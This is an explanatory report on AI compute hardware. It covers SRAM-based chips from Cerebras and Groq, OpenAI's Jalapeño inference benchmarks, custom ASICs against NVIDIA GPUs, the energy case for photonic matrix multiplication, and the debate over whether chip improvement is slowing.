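Cerebras and Groq store weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, instead of in HBM beside it. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit, so very little fits on a normal chip.

Cerebras makes one chip out of a whole wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers usually cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times the B200's bandwidth. The 70-gigabyte model from earlier would need two wafers, which could read all its weights in under two microseconds. Other delays, such as passing results from one layer to the next, would then limit the speed instead of memory bandwidth. In August 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*. That is up to 14 times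 its standard speed. Cerebras has also trained models on its machines, but the best known, the Cerebras-GPT family, have at most 13 billion parameters.

Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the same weights would fill about 305 chips. To make hundreds of chips act as one, Groq's compiler schedules the clock cycle of every operation and transfer in advance. The chip has no caches or schedulers that could change the timing.

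In December 2025, NVIDIA took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, reportedly for $20 billion, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU. Three months later, it announced racks of Groq chips that would share decode with Rubin GPUs. The deal suggests that NVIDIA saw fast decode as a weakness of GPUs. It also means customers who want such a chip may end up buying it from NVIDIA.

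### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June. The company designed the chip for inference, and Broadcom turned the design into silicon. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compared the chip with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation on three open models, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

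| Model | NVIDIA chip | Peak tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño / NVIDIA | Time for a whole request | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

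The throughput figures count both prompt tokens and generated tokens, and most are prompt tokens. OpenAI also divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. At full load, Jalapeño is more efficient by this measure, but often slower per chip. Multiplying by the power ratings puts its throughput about 11% above the GB200's on GPT-OSS, but 17% below the GB300's on DeepSeek R1 and 23% below on Kimi.

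The rating also leaves out host processors, switches and other equipment. According to Shan and colleagues' figures, a rack of 128 Jalapeño chips and its host rack draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. NVIDIA's systems have this overhead too. When SemiAnalysis counted all the power a site draws, Jalapeño still ranked above every other chip in its charts.

The lead is much larger at high speeds with few users. OpenAI reports 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens per second per user. That is the GB300's top speed, which it reaches only by serving very few users at once. The comparison is therefore much more relevant to a service that sells speed than to one that answers millions of ordinary requests.

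Jalapeño reads its HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, at 15.4 terabytes per second, about twice the B200's rate, but bandwidth alone doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or about 20 gigabytes in the 4-bit format. Eight Jalapeño chips could read that in 0.16 milliseconds, but each token took 1.43 milliseconds on Jalapeño and 5.9 on the GB300. If the tests used about eight chips, both systems spent most of their time on something other than reading weights.

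OpenAI's design is meant to reduce those other delays. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the chip has 64 slices of processor cores, each with its own slice of memory. A core gets most of the data it needs from nearby memory, and a separate network handles the remaining exchanges. A GPU sends every request through a more complicated memory system and hides the wait by working on large batches, which a single user doesn't provide.

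OpenAI also runs prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the response) on the same chips, although many data centres separate them. Separate pools are more efficient when the mix of reading and writing is steady, but when it shifts, one pool sits idle while requests queue for the other.

A weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI supplied all the numbers. It invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory, where Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs and checked that the answers were as accurate as those from NVIDIA chips, but they did not run the full suite. They also had no results for long agent conversations, where software for managing the KV cache matters more.

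They also call the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño's real competitors are chips like Rubin, which also use HBM4. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early Rubin systems did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 on DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis still puts Jalapeño ahead of Rubin in written tokens per megawatt, even though Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. The Rubin tests were run in July on engineering samples with immature software, so the ranking could change.

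OpenAI's users have probably not benefited from its Jalapeño chip yet. In August, the company planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. In October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* described the chip as "being deployed internally", but did not give the number of chips. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* carried a report, which Reuters could not verify, of talks about installing about 300 megawatts of the chips. That would be up to 240,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. SemiAnalysis expects most of the chips to be produced in late 2027.

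Jalapeño will also not replace GPUs in pre-training. Most of its arithmetic power is in a 4-bit format that may be too coarse for training, and OpenAI says it will keep buying NVIDIA's chips for both kinds of work. Jalapeño could contribute to new models only by generating rollouts and synthetic data.

### Which leading models ASICs have trained

ASICs already have a long record in pre-training. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Apple trained the larger of its 2024 language models on 8,192 of them. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs for Claude, though it doesn't publish how much of any one model's training ran on each. By November 2025, it had committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok were trained on NVIDIA GPUs.

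Google and Anthropic use ASICs as others use GPUs, to train large transformers with as much compute as they can afford. So far, ASICs have been a means of scaling rather than an alternative to it. Developers using ASICs and developers using GPUs have each had the best model at times. Google has had TPUs for a decade, so if they made model creation much faster, it should have pulled away from its rivals. It hasn't, although differences in spending, data and staff could hide a modest advantage.

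Anthropic is now committing large sums to custom chips. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that the company's filing for a stock-market listing shows $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google. Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts of computing equipment that Broadcom expects to sell by early 2028.

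### How much of the world's compute is custom

By Epoch AI's count, NVIDIA's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's installed AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google's and Amazon's ASICs made up most of the rest, which also included AMD's GPUs, so the ASIC share was somewhat below 40%.

In January 2026, TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taiwan, forecast that machines with ASICs would make up 27.8% of that year's AI server shipments, against 69.7% for machines with GPUs. This forecast can't be put on the same trend line as Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI measures the total computing power of installed chips, while TrendForce counts the servers shipped in one year, regardless of their size. Omdia, another research firm, counts chips sold, and expects custom chips to overtake GPUs by that measure as early as 2028. If the typical ASIC remained weaker than the typical GPU,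 custom chips would overtake GPUs in number before they did in total computing power.

### How much of the saving is NVIDIA's margin

At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's share of spending on AI chips was well above its share of installed computing power, so owners of custom chips (ASICs) evidently got more computing power per dollar. Sceptics object that this advantage has little to do with specialisation, because NVIDIA keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue as gross profit and anyone who avoids paying that margin will look efficient.

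For TPUs, the objection is largely right. Independent tests are recent. The Decoder noted that Google submitted no Ironwood results to the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, though Google (2026) did enter the chip in November's training round. SemiAnalysis published the first outside inference results in September, for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters at 8-bit precision. At 100 tokens per second per user, it put the cost of a million tokens at $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Ironwood was cheaper per token because it costs less per hour, but it was slower over much of the range. The test also left out speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode, both of which help GPUs.

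SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* repeats the calculation with two prices for the TPU. TCO, or total cost of ownership, includes power and buildings as well as chips. With 256 requests at once, an outside customer gets 50% more tokens per dollar from Ironwood than from a B200. Google, which pays no markup, gets 77% more. The hardware is the same, so pricing alone changes the result by about a sixth.

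The same method gives a rough comparison without NVIDIA's markup. Google's 77% lead would vanish if the B200's total cost fell by 43%. With a gross margin of 75%, removing the markup would cut the total by that much if NVIDIA's hardware made up 58% of it, which is plausible for a data centre full of GPUs. If NVIDIA sold at cost, the B200 and Ironwood might be about equal.

Jalapeño's lead over Rubin in tokens per watt is harder to dismiss in this way, because profit margins don't affect that measure. Shan and colleagues find the two chips almost level when measured in dollars, again with only Rubin using speculative decoding. They attribute part, but not all, of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margins.

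The size of the saving matters more to a developer than its source. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so a chip that is no better than a GPU but costs a third less lets a developer buy 1.5 times as many on the same budget. A price advantage is easier to lose than an engineering one, since NVIDIA could cut its prices without designing a new chip.

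## The case for computing with light

A custom digital chip does every multiplication with transistors, so a matrix with twice as many weights takes about twice as much energy. In a photonic processor, light does the multiplying and adding as it passes through the device, and most of the energy goes into converting numbers to light and back. A larger matrix spreads that energy over more multiplications. If photonic processors can beat GPUs and custom digital chips, this will be the main reason.

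### What light does better than wires

The speed of light contributes little to the case for photonic computing. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) calls the opposite belief a common misconception. In a silicon chip, light travels at 30 to 50% of its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a well-designed electrical transmission line.

Light has an advantage over wires when one signal has to travel far or reach many places. An ordinary wire on a chip has resistance, and the chip must charge it like a small capacitor, so its delay grows faster than its length. Engineers have to add amplifiers, which take up space and use power. The delay in an optical waveguide depends almost entirely on its length, and light crosses a centimetre-sized chip in less than about 100 picoseconds.

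Light of different colours can also share a waveguide with almost no interference, so one device can process many numbers at once. Optical processors need this parallelism because their components are orders of magnitude larger than transistors.

### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

In the earlier example, a systolic array multiplied the token vector (5, 6) by the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 23 and 34. The main optical designs can all do the same calculation, but in different ways.

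A Mach-Zehnder interferometer (MZI) mixes two beams. A first coupler divides each beam equally between two arms, a small heater delays the light in one arm by an adjustable phase θ, and a second coupler recombines the arms. The waves then reinforce or cancel each other to a degree that depends on θ. If the incoming waves have amplitudes x₁ and x₂, the outgoing amplitudes, apart from a phase they share, are

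y₁ = sin(θ/2) x₁ + cos(θ/2) x₂

y₂ = cos(θ/2) x₁ − sin(θ/2) x₂

This is a product with a 2 × 2 matrix. However, an MZI only redistributes light between the two beams, so it can't produce every such matrix. Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, got around this with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as M = UΣV*. The factors U and V* only redistribute light, and Σ scales each beam separately. An arbitrary 2 × 2 matrix therefore takes one MZI, two attenuators and another MZI. Attenuators can only dim the light, so the optics calculate a scaled-down result and electronics multiply it back up:

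| Stage | Setting | Upper beam | Lower beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 5 | 6 |
| First MZI | sin(θ/2) = 0.405, cos(θ/2) = 0.915 | 7.51 | 2.15 |
| Attenuators | 1 and 0.067 | 7.51 | 0.14 |
| Second MZI, lower input inverted | sin(θ/2) = 0.576, cos(θ/2) = 0.817 | 4.21 | 6.22 |
| Electronic scaling | 5.465 | 23 | 34 |

A mesh of MZIs does the same for larger matrices. U and V* each need N(N − 1)/2 interferometers. Adding N attenuators brings the total to N² elements, or a million for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Changing the weights requires a new decomposition and new phases throughout the mesh, so this design suits weights that stay fixed.

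Microring weight banks encode inputs as brightness instead of wave amplitude. A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide beside a straight one. It draws off light of one colour, and slightly warming the ring changes how much it removes. Each input has its own colour, each ring sets one weight, and a detector adds up the light that gets through. If the inputs have brightnesses of 5 and 6, and their rings let through a quarter and three quarters of the light, the detector reads 1.25 + 4.5 = 5.75, which is a quarter of 23. If a second bank lets through half of the first input and all of the second, its detector reads 8.5, a quarter of 34.

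Rings are much more compact than MZIs but sensitive to temperature. They also have trouble with signs, because brightness can't be negative. Splitting both factors into positive and negative parts turns one multiplication into four. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, avoid the split with the identity

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

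One branch of the interferometer cell shifts the light's phase in proportion to the square of the two inputs' sum, and the other in proportion to the square of their difference. Subtracting one detector reading from the other gives the product of the inputs with the correct sign.

Free-space systems send light through open space instead of waveguides. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that displayed the input vector and shone copies of it through a spatial light modulator, a panel whose pixels each let through a set fraction of the light. Each pixel holds one weight, so a 10-megapixel panel can do 10 million multiplications at once. Diffractive systems replace the panel with patterned layers that bend and mix the light. They need very little power, but their weights are usually fixed during manufacturing, so they can't switch to a new model.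 The simplest example is a lens, which performs a Fourier transform (a breakdown of a signal into its frequencies) without power.

Time-multiplexed designs send both the inputs and the weights as pulses of light. For example, a detector receives light representing 5 × 1 in the first step and 6 × 3 in the next, and its accumulated charge represents the sum, 23. The processor in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* computes a whole network layer this way with only two modulators, at 120 billion operations per second. In a crossbar, N rows of light cross N columns at N² points, so each pulse takes part in N products. Because neither factor is fixed in the hardware, these designs can also handle attention, in which both factors change with the text.

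### Why the energy per multiplication falls

Multiplying an N × N matrix by a vector takes N² multiply-accumulate steps (MACs), each one multiplication and one addition. The device has to convert N inputs into light and N results back into electrical signals. If every conversion costs an energy E, then

energy per MAC = 2N × E / N² = 2E/N

If E is 1 picojoule, conversion uses 0.25 picojoules per MAC in an 8 × 8 device and 0.002 in a 1,000 × 1,000 device. An H100 running at its peak speed and rated power of 700 watts uses 1.4 picojoules per MAC on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.7 on 8-bit ones. The H100 figures cover the whole GPU, including its memory, while 2E/N leaves out the optical system's lasers and memory. At N = 1,000, though, the lasers and memory could use hundreds of times as much energy as conversion before the optical system used as much as the GPU.

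One picojoule per number is also optimistic. Anderson and colleagues assume about 1 picojoule per bit for memory access and conversion together, so an 8-bit number would take 8 picojoules. The small device would then use 2 picojoules per MAC, more than the GPU, while the large one would use 0.016, still far less than the GPU.

The formula also assumes that the weights are already in place. If the device must load all N² weights to process a single vector, those conversions alone cost E per MAC, and the 1,000 × 1,000 device uses 1.002 picojoules instead of 0.002. Reusing the weights brings the cost down again. If each loaded matrix processes T tokens before the next one replaces it,

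energy per MAC = E × (2/N + 1/T)

For a 2,000-token prompt, this gives 0.0025 picojoules. Light therefore suits prefill, and in principle training, because both use each weight for many tokens. Decode for a single user has T = 1, so it benefits only if all the model's weights stay loaded in the optical arrays. Holding 70 billion weights would take 70,000 arrays of 1,000 × 1,000.

Results from small devices confirm that energy efficiency depends on size. LightIN, a programmable mesh of 40 optical units, has a reported energy use of 1.875 picojoules per MAC for matrices of up to 4 × 4, with a precision of about 6 bits. An H100 uses less energy per MAC and produces a more precise result.

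Zhu and colleagues simulated complete processors, including lasers, converters and memory. Each design had eight 8 × 8 cores, 12 colours of light, 8-bit precision and a 5-gigahertz clock. The time-multiplexed crossbar did more operations per joule than NVIDIA's B200. Meshes and ring banks were less efficient because the electronics around them used most of the energy. The result suggests that a good design can be more energy-efficient than a GPU even with small cores, but it comes from a simulation, and Zhu helped invent the crossbar.

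### Bigger models, bigger savings?

If 2E/N is right, a wider language model should gain more from optics. Anderson and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University, tested whether this holds after accounting for noise.

They used a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2, whose internal vectors had 768 entries. Their apparatus was too small and slow to run the whole model, so they ran a sample of its dot products (the sums of products that make up a matrix multiplication) through the display and panel. They then simulated the full model with the errors they had measured. Unless the noise was very high, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by less than 1.

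Light is also noisy because it arrives as separate photons. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count typically varies by √n, which is a relative error of 1/√n. This error depends only on the total number of photons at the detector, so doubling the number of terms in a dot product halves the light each term needs. Wider models therefore need less light per MAC, as well as less conversion. In simulations of models with widths from 192 to 1,536, the number of photons needed per MAC to match an 8-bit digital processor fell almost in proportion to 1/width.

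The team assumed in their energy estimates that the device had a 10-gigahertz clock and enough room for all of a model's weights, which would be loaded once and never replaced. They compared it with an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, and assumed that the GPU uses 0.3 picojoules per MAC. They estimated no energy saving for small models, a 140-fold saving for MT-NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, and an 8,500-fold saving for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion parameters.

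These savings depend on the width of a model's matrices rather than its number of parameters. The team estimates that putting all of GPT-3's parameters into one layer would raise its saving from about 80-fold to 1,600-fold, though such a model might predict text badly. Developers have been moving toward designs that benefit less, such as mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, which add parameters without making each matrix wider.

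Anderson and colleagues calculate that, to cut energy use by a factor of 100, the hardware would also have to be large and fast enough to multiply a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix by a vector every 0.1 nanoseconds. Speed saves energy because holding a weight in place uses power continuously, 5.6 microwatts in their model. At full speed, that adds only 0.00056 picojoules to each MAC. At one matrix-vector product per microsecond, it would add 5.6 picojoules and eliminate the advantage over a GPU.

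GPUs will keep improving while optical hardware is developed. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in the efficiency of digital processors every seven years. If the optical hardware takes ten years to build, GPUs will have improved about 27-fold by then, and its 140-fold saving will have shrunk to about fivefold. The team still expects a gain of several orders of magnitude because it expects models to become much larger. More efficient memory access and signal conversion would help optics too, so its advantage should shrink less than this calculation suggests.

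### What optical processors have run

Shen and colleagues built their mesh at MIT from 56 MZIs and used it to tell four spoken vowels apart. The mesh identified 138 of 180 test recordings correctly, or 76.7%, compared with 91.7% in a simulation. A conventional computer had trained the network, and electronics applied the nonlinear function between its layers. The team predicted that such networks could be at least 100 times faster than electronic ones and 1,000 times more efficient.

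Yichen Shen, one of the study's two lead authors, went on to Lightelligence, and the other, Nicholas Harris, founded Lightmatter. In 2025, both companies described much larger processors in *Nature*. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both, though its authors work for Lightelligence. The figures for Iris Nova, a server from the Oxford spin-off Lumai, come from the company's *Designed for the Inference Era*.

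| System | Matrix | Precision | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT mesh (2016) | 4 × 4 | analog | four vowels | 76.7% |
| Lightelligence PACE (2025) | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits on average | optimisation problems | reliable convergence, no percentage given |
| Lightmatter's processor (2025) | four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit format with shared scale factors | image recognition, language, Atari games | 97.8% of the 32-bit result on one image test |
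| Lumai Iris Nova (2026) | up to 2,048 × 2,048 | equivalent to 4 or 8 bits | Llama 8B and 70B | none given |

PACE combines more than 16,000 optical components with an electronic control chip, and one pass takes 3 nanoseconds. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, explains that the inputs are bits, sent as dark or bright light. The optics weight and add them, and the electronics compare each sum with a threshold to produce new bits. PACE repeats this process with the new bits until it reaches a solution. Liu and colleagues say this is about 100 times faster than a GPU, while Dumé reports a factor of 500 for one type of problem. Neither speedup applies directly to language models, which pass more precise values through many different layers and can't just repeat the same one.

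Lightmatter's processor is a closer test because it ran BERT, an early transformer for language, and the ResNet image model without retraining either. Like NVIDIA's 4-bit format, it gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor. It also amplifies the analog results before converting them to digital, to preserve small differences. Electronics still provide control and memory, set the weights at the light detectors, and keep about a million optical elements stable.

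Lightmatter's chip does 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. An H100 GPU has a 16-bit peak 15 times higher and uses about nine times the power, so it does roughly 1.7 times as much work per joule. Lightmatter came close to digital accuracy but did not show an energy saving. In *A New Kind of Computer*, the company presents the processor as a look ahead and says it is now fully committed to connecting chips with light.

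Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids repeated digital conversion by passing values back and forth between optics and analog electronics until they settle. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) applied it to image classification, regression, medical imaging and the settlement of financial transactions, but not to language models.

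Most newer research devices are small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs, fitted into a standard rack unit that researchers can control from PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks. The prototype that Ning and colleagues built multiplies vectors of four numbers 12,500 times per second. They project that a larger and faster version would need about 0.21 picojoules per MAC with fixed weights and 0.43 when both factors change, as attention requires, so attention would use about twice as much energy per MAC.

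In November 2026, the Russian bank Sberbank announced a prototype that multiplies a 32 × 32 matrix by a vector 600 million times per second, according to CNews' *Новый оптоэлектронный тензорный процессор Сбербанка выполняет 1 трлн операций в секунду* (2026). That is about 1.2 trillion operations per second. Lightmatter's processor had reached more than 50 times that rate a year and a half earlier, though Sberbank compares its prototype to the best optical accelerators in the world.

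Two companies have shown optics working on large language models. In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT demonstrated its NPU Gen 2+ processor alongside an AMD GPU. The optics calculated a Fourier transform that replaced a computationally intensive part of attention. *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) points out that the announcement did not compare speed or energy. The replacement also changes the model, so a fair test would have to compare the quality of its answers too. Q.ANT plans to sell systems from the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*.

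In *A first for optical compute* (April 2026), Lumai says its Iris Nova server is the first optical system to run language models with billions of parameters in real time. Free-space optics do the large matrix multiplications, and a digital processor handles control and software. Lumai recommends the server for prefill, with other chips doing the decode. That fits the energy formula, since the energy used to load each matrix can be spread over a prompt of thousands of tokens. But the optics hold at most 4.2 million weights at a time, so a single engine would have to reload nearly 17,000 times to process a prompt with Llama 70B. Lumai doesn't say how long this takes or how many tokens per second the server processes.

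Lumai also claims "up to 90% lower energy consumption than conventional architectures", but this remains unverified. The company names neither the chip nor the workload used in the comparison, and Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) attributes the figure to the company without testing it. Lumai's most ambitious efficiency figure, 100 trillion operations per second per watt, is for its planned Aura and Tetra servers, and would be about 13 times what NVIDIA's GB200 achieves at its 4-bit peak and rated power. Data-centre operators and research institutions can evaluate the current server, Iris Nova, so they could at least test the claims about that one.

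## The case that chip improvement is slowing

Anderson and colleagues expected digital chips to become ten times more efficient every seven years, which would cancel much of the energy advantage they predict for photonic processors. Sceptics doubt that digital chips can keep up that pace. They argue that smaller transistors no longer bring the savings they once did, and that designers have compensated with changes they can repeat only a few times. If they are right, developers will increasingly have to spend more to get more computing power.

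### The end of Dennard scaling

A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V its voltage and f its switching frequency. Until about 2005, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage together, a rule known as Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If every dimension halves, so do the capacitance and the voltage, while the frequency can double. Each transistor then needs

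½ × (½)² × 2 = ¼

of its former power. Four fit into the space of one, so the chip can do eight times as much work with no more power.

Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With a fixed voltage, the calculation becomes ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with four times as many transistors needs four times the power. Power then rose until it reached the limits of cooling (UC Santa Cruz lecture slides, 2019). Designers stopped raising frequencies much and began to leave parts of each chip switched off, which engineers call dark silicon. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimates that a very large chip with 5-nanometre transistors could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre one, but that a power limit of 800 watts cuts this to about 300 times.

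Transistors are still getting smaller. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives these estimates relative to the 12-nanometre process (the numbers are names for generations of manufacturing, not measured sizes):

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power per transistor | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Switching delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
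| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Moving from a 5-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process fits 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area, but each transistor uses as much power as before and costs only 4% less. On-chip memory has shrunk even less. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, has a basic SRAM cell of about 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process.

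*Defying Moore* also estimates how much better transistors help a language model. It assumes that 64% of the running time depends on arithmetic, 26% on memory bandwidth and 10% on other delays. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and shortens the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

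In the model, chips improve by a factor of only 1.45 from 7 to 3 nanometres. Real GPUs have improved by more, partly because they also got faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the model treats as a separate technology.

### Gains that run out

Lower precision has been the easiest way to make up for slower progress in transistors. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 gave two doublings of peak speed. At most two more doublings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, even if models could tolerate numbers with only four or two possible values. The memory saving would be smaller than the gain in speed, because blocks of numbers also need shared scale factors. With the same scale factors as NVFP4, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number instead of 4.5, a 1.8-fold reduction.

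With training compute growing about fivefold a year, each doubling covers only five months of growth.

Four bits may also be close to the best compromise. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Tim Dettmers (2026) says he left research on low-precision formats in 2024, partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. He had helped establish which formats and block sizes work best, and he says Blackwell implements those findings in hardware. In his view, further changes will only trade memory for speed, or speed for memory.

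Lithography machines can't print a single piece of silicon much larger than 800 square millimetres, so NVIDIA joined two pieces to make the B200. NVIDIA can build larger packages with four or more pieces, but each piece adds cost and power use. Joining pieces saves time and energy on communication, but that saving should shrink once most of the traffic already runs over fast links.

### The accelerator wall

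Specialisation is the other way to get more from the same transistors. To find out how much it had contributed, Fuchs and Wentzlaff, two engineers at Princeton University, divided each chip's measured gain by the gain its transistors alone should have brought. They called the result the chip specialisation return:

return = total gain / gain from better and more numerous transistors

They estimated the denominator by using the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to work out how many transistors a chip of a given size, manufacturing process and power limit could keep active. Gains from anything else, including better algorithms and software, count as specialisation.

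Bitcoin mining is the clearest example, because the chips only ever have to compute one fixed function. Mining ASICs became 510 times faster per square millimetre in less than four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the return was 510/307, or about 1.7. The other cases, measured up to about 2018, look like this:

| Chips and task | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return |
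|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 510 times | 1.7 |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64 times | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs in five game tests | 4.2 to 5.9 times | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| FPGAs running the AlexNet image model | 24 times | up to 6 |

A return below 1 means that performance rose less than the transistors should have allowed. The big gains from specialisation came when an application moved to a new type of chip. The first Bitcoin ASICs were roughly 1,000 times faster per square millimetre than a CPU, and Google's first TPU was 80 times more energy-efficient than CPUs on neural networks. After such a jump, most further progress came from better transistors. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, adds that dark silicon will also limit designs that gain speed by adding parallel units, as GPUs do.

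FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, did better on neural networks because the field was young and researchers were still finding better algorithms. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as well.

The paper assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation of transistors, but manufacturers have since gone further. Its main finding still fits NVIDIA's GPUs fairly well. NVIDIA makes the H100 and the B200 with closely related versions of the same process. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors and about 2.3 times the peak speed at 16 bits. Dividing the gain in speed by the gain in transistors gives a return of about 0.9. At 4 bits, the B200's peak speed is four times its 16-bit peak. Lower precision therefore accounts for all of the gain in peak speed beyond what the extra transistors provide.

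Inference chips fit the theory less well. Jalapeño's lead over Rubin in tokens per megawatt suggests that designers still had something to gain from a narrower chip. *Defying Moore* models a 12-nanometre design called Galileo and finds that it would outperform the A100 and H100 on neural networks. The design omits parts of a GPU that neural networks don't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic and very large register files. Nobody has shown that performance on a manufactured Galileo chip, but the result suggests that the returns from specialising chips for neural networks hadn't levelled off with the H100.

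### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, Dettmers made the strongest case for the sceptics in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He starts with the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, and a larger memory is slower because its cells are further away. A designer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory can supply with data.

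He argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later progress came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, circuits that move blocks of data in the background, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects better connections within racks and data centres to bring further gains, but only until 2026 or 2027. He accepts that HBM could still improve and that better packaging could make chips cheaper.

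Slower chip improvement matters because each equal step in model quality needs a multiple of the compute used for the last. Suppose that multiple is ten. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, then after 5.6 years the next step costs no more than the last one did. If chips stop improving, the next step will always cost ten times as much as the last, and the one after that a hundred times as much. Dettmers therefore expected only one or two more years of scaling, though he accepts that more compute makes models better.

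Dettmers's date of 2018 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which performance per dollar rose by about half each year from 2023 to 2025, even without counting lower precision as a gain. The nearly flat stretch before the middle of 2024 fits his account much better. Rubin is harder for him to explain. Its memory is 2.75 times faster than the B200's, and early systems already did several times as much work per megawatt as the GB200. Dettmers can attribute part of that to the two areas he exempted, HBM and rack design, but those exceptions are then large enough to undermine the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully.

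Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he puts utilisation at about 20% in recent large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's, and often below 10% in inference. He also points out that current models were trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest clusters hasn't appeared yet. Together AI sells access to GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

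Raising training utilisation from 20% to 62%, the level NVIDIA's benchmark of a small Llama model reached, would make a run about three times faster on the same chips. But utilisation has risen by only about 10% a year, and at that rate doubling it would take seven years. The gains from higher utilisation are also limited, like those from lower precision.

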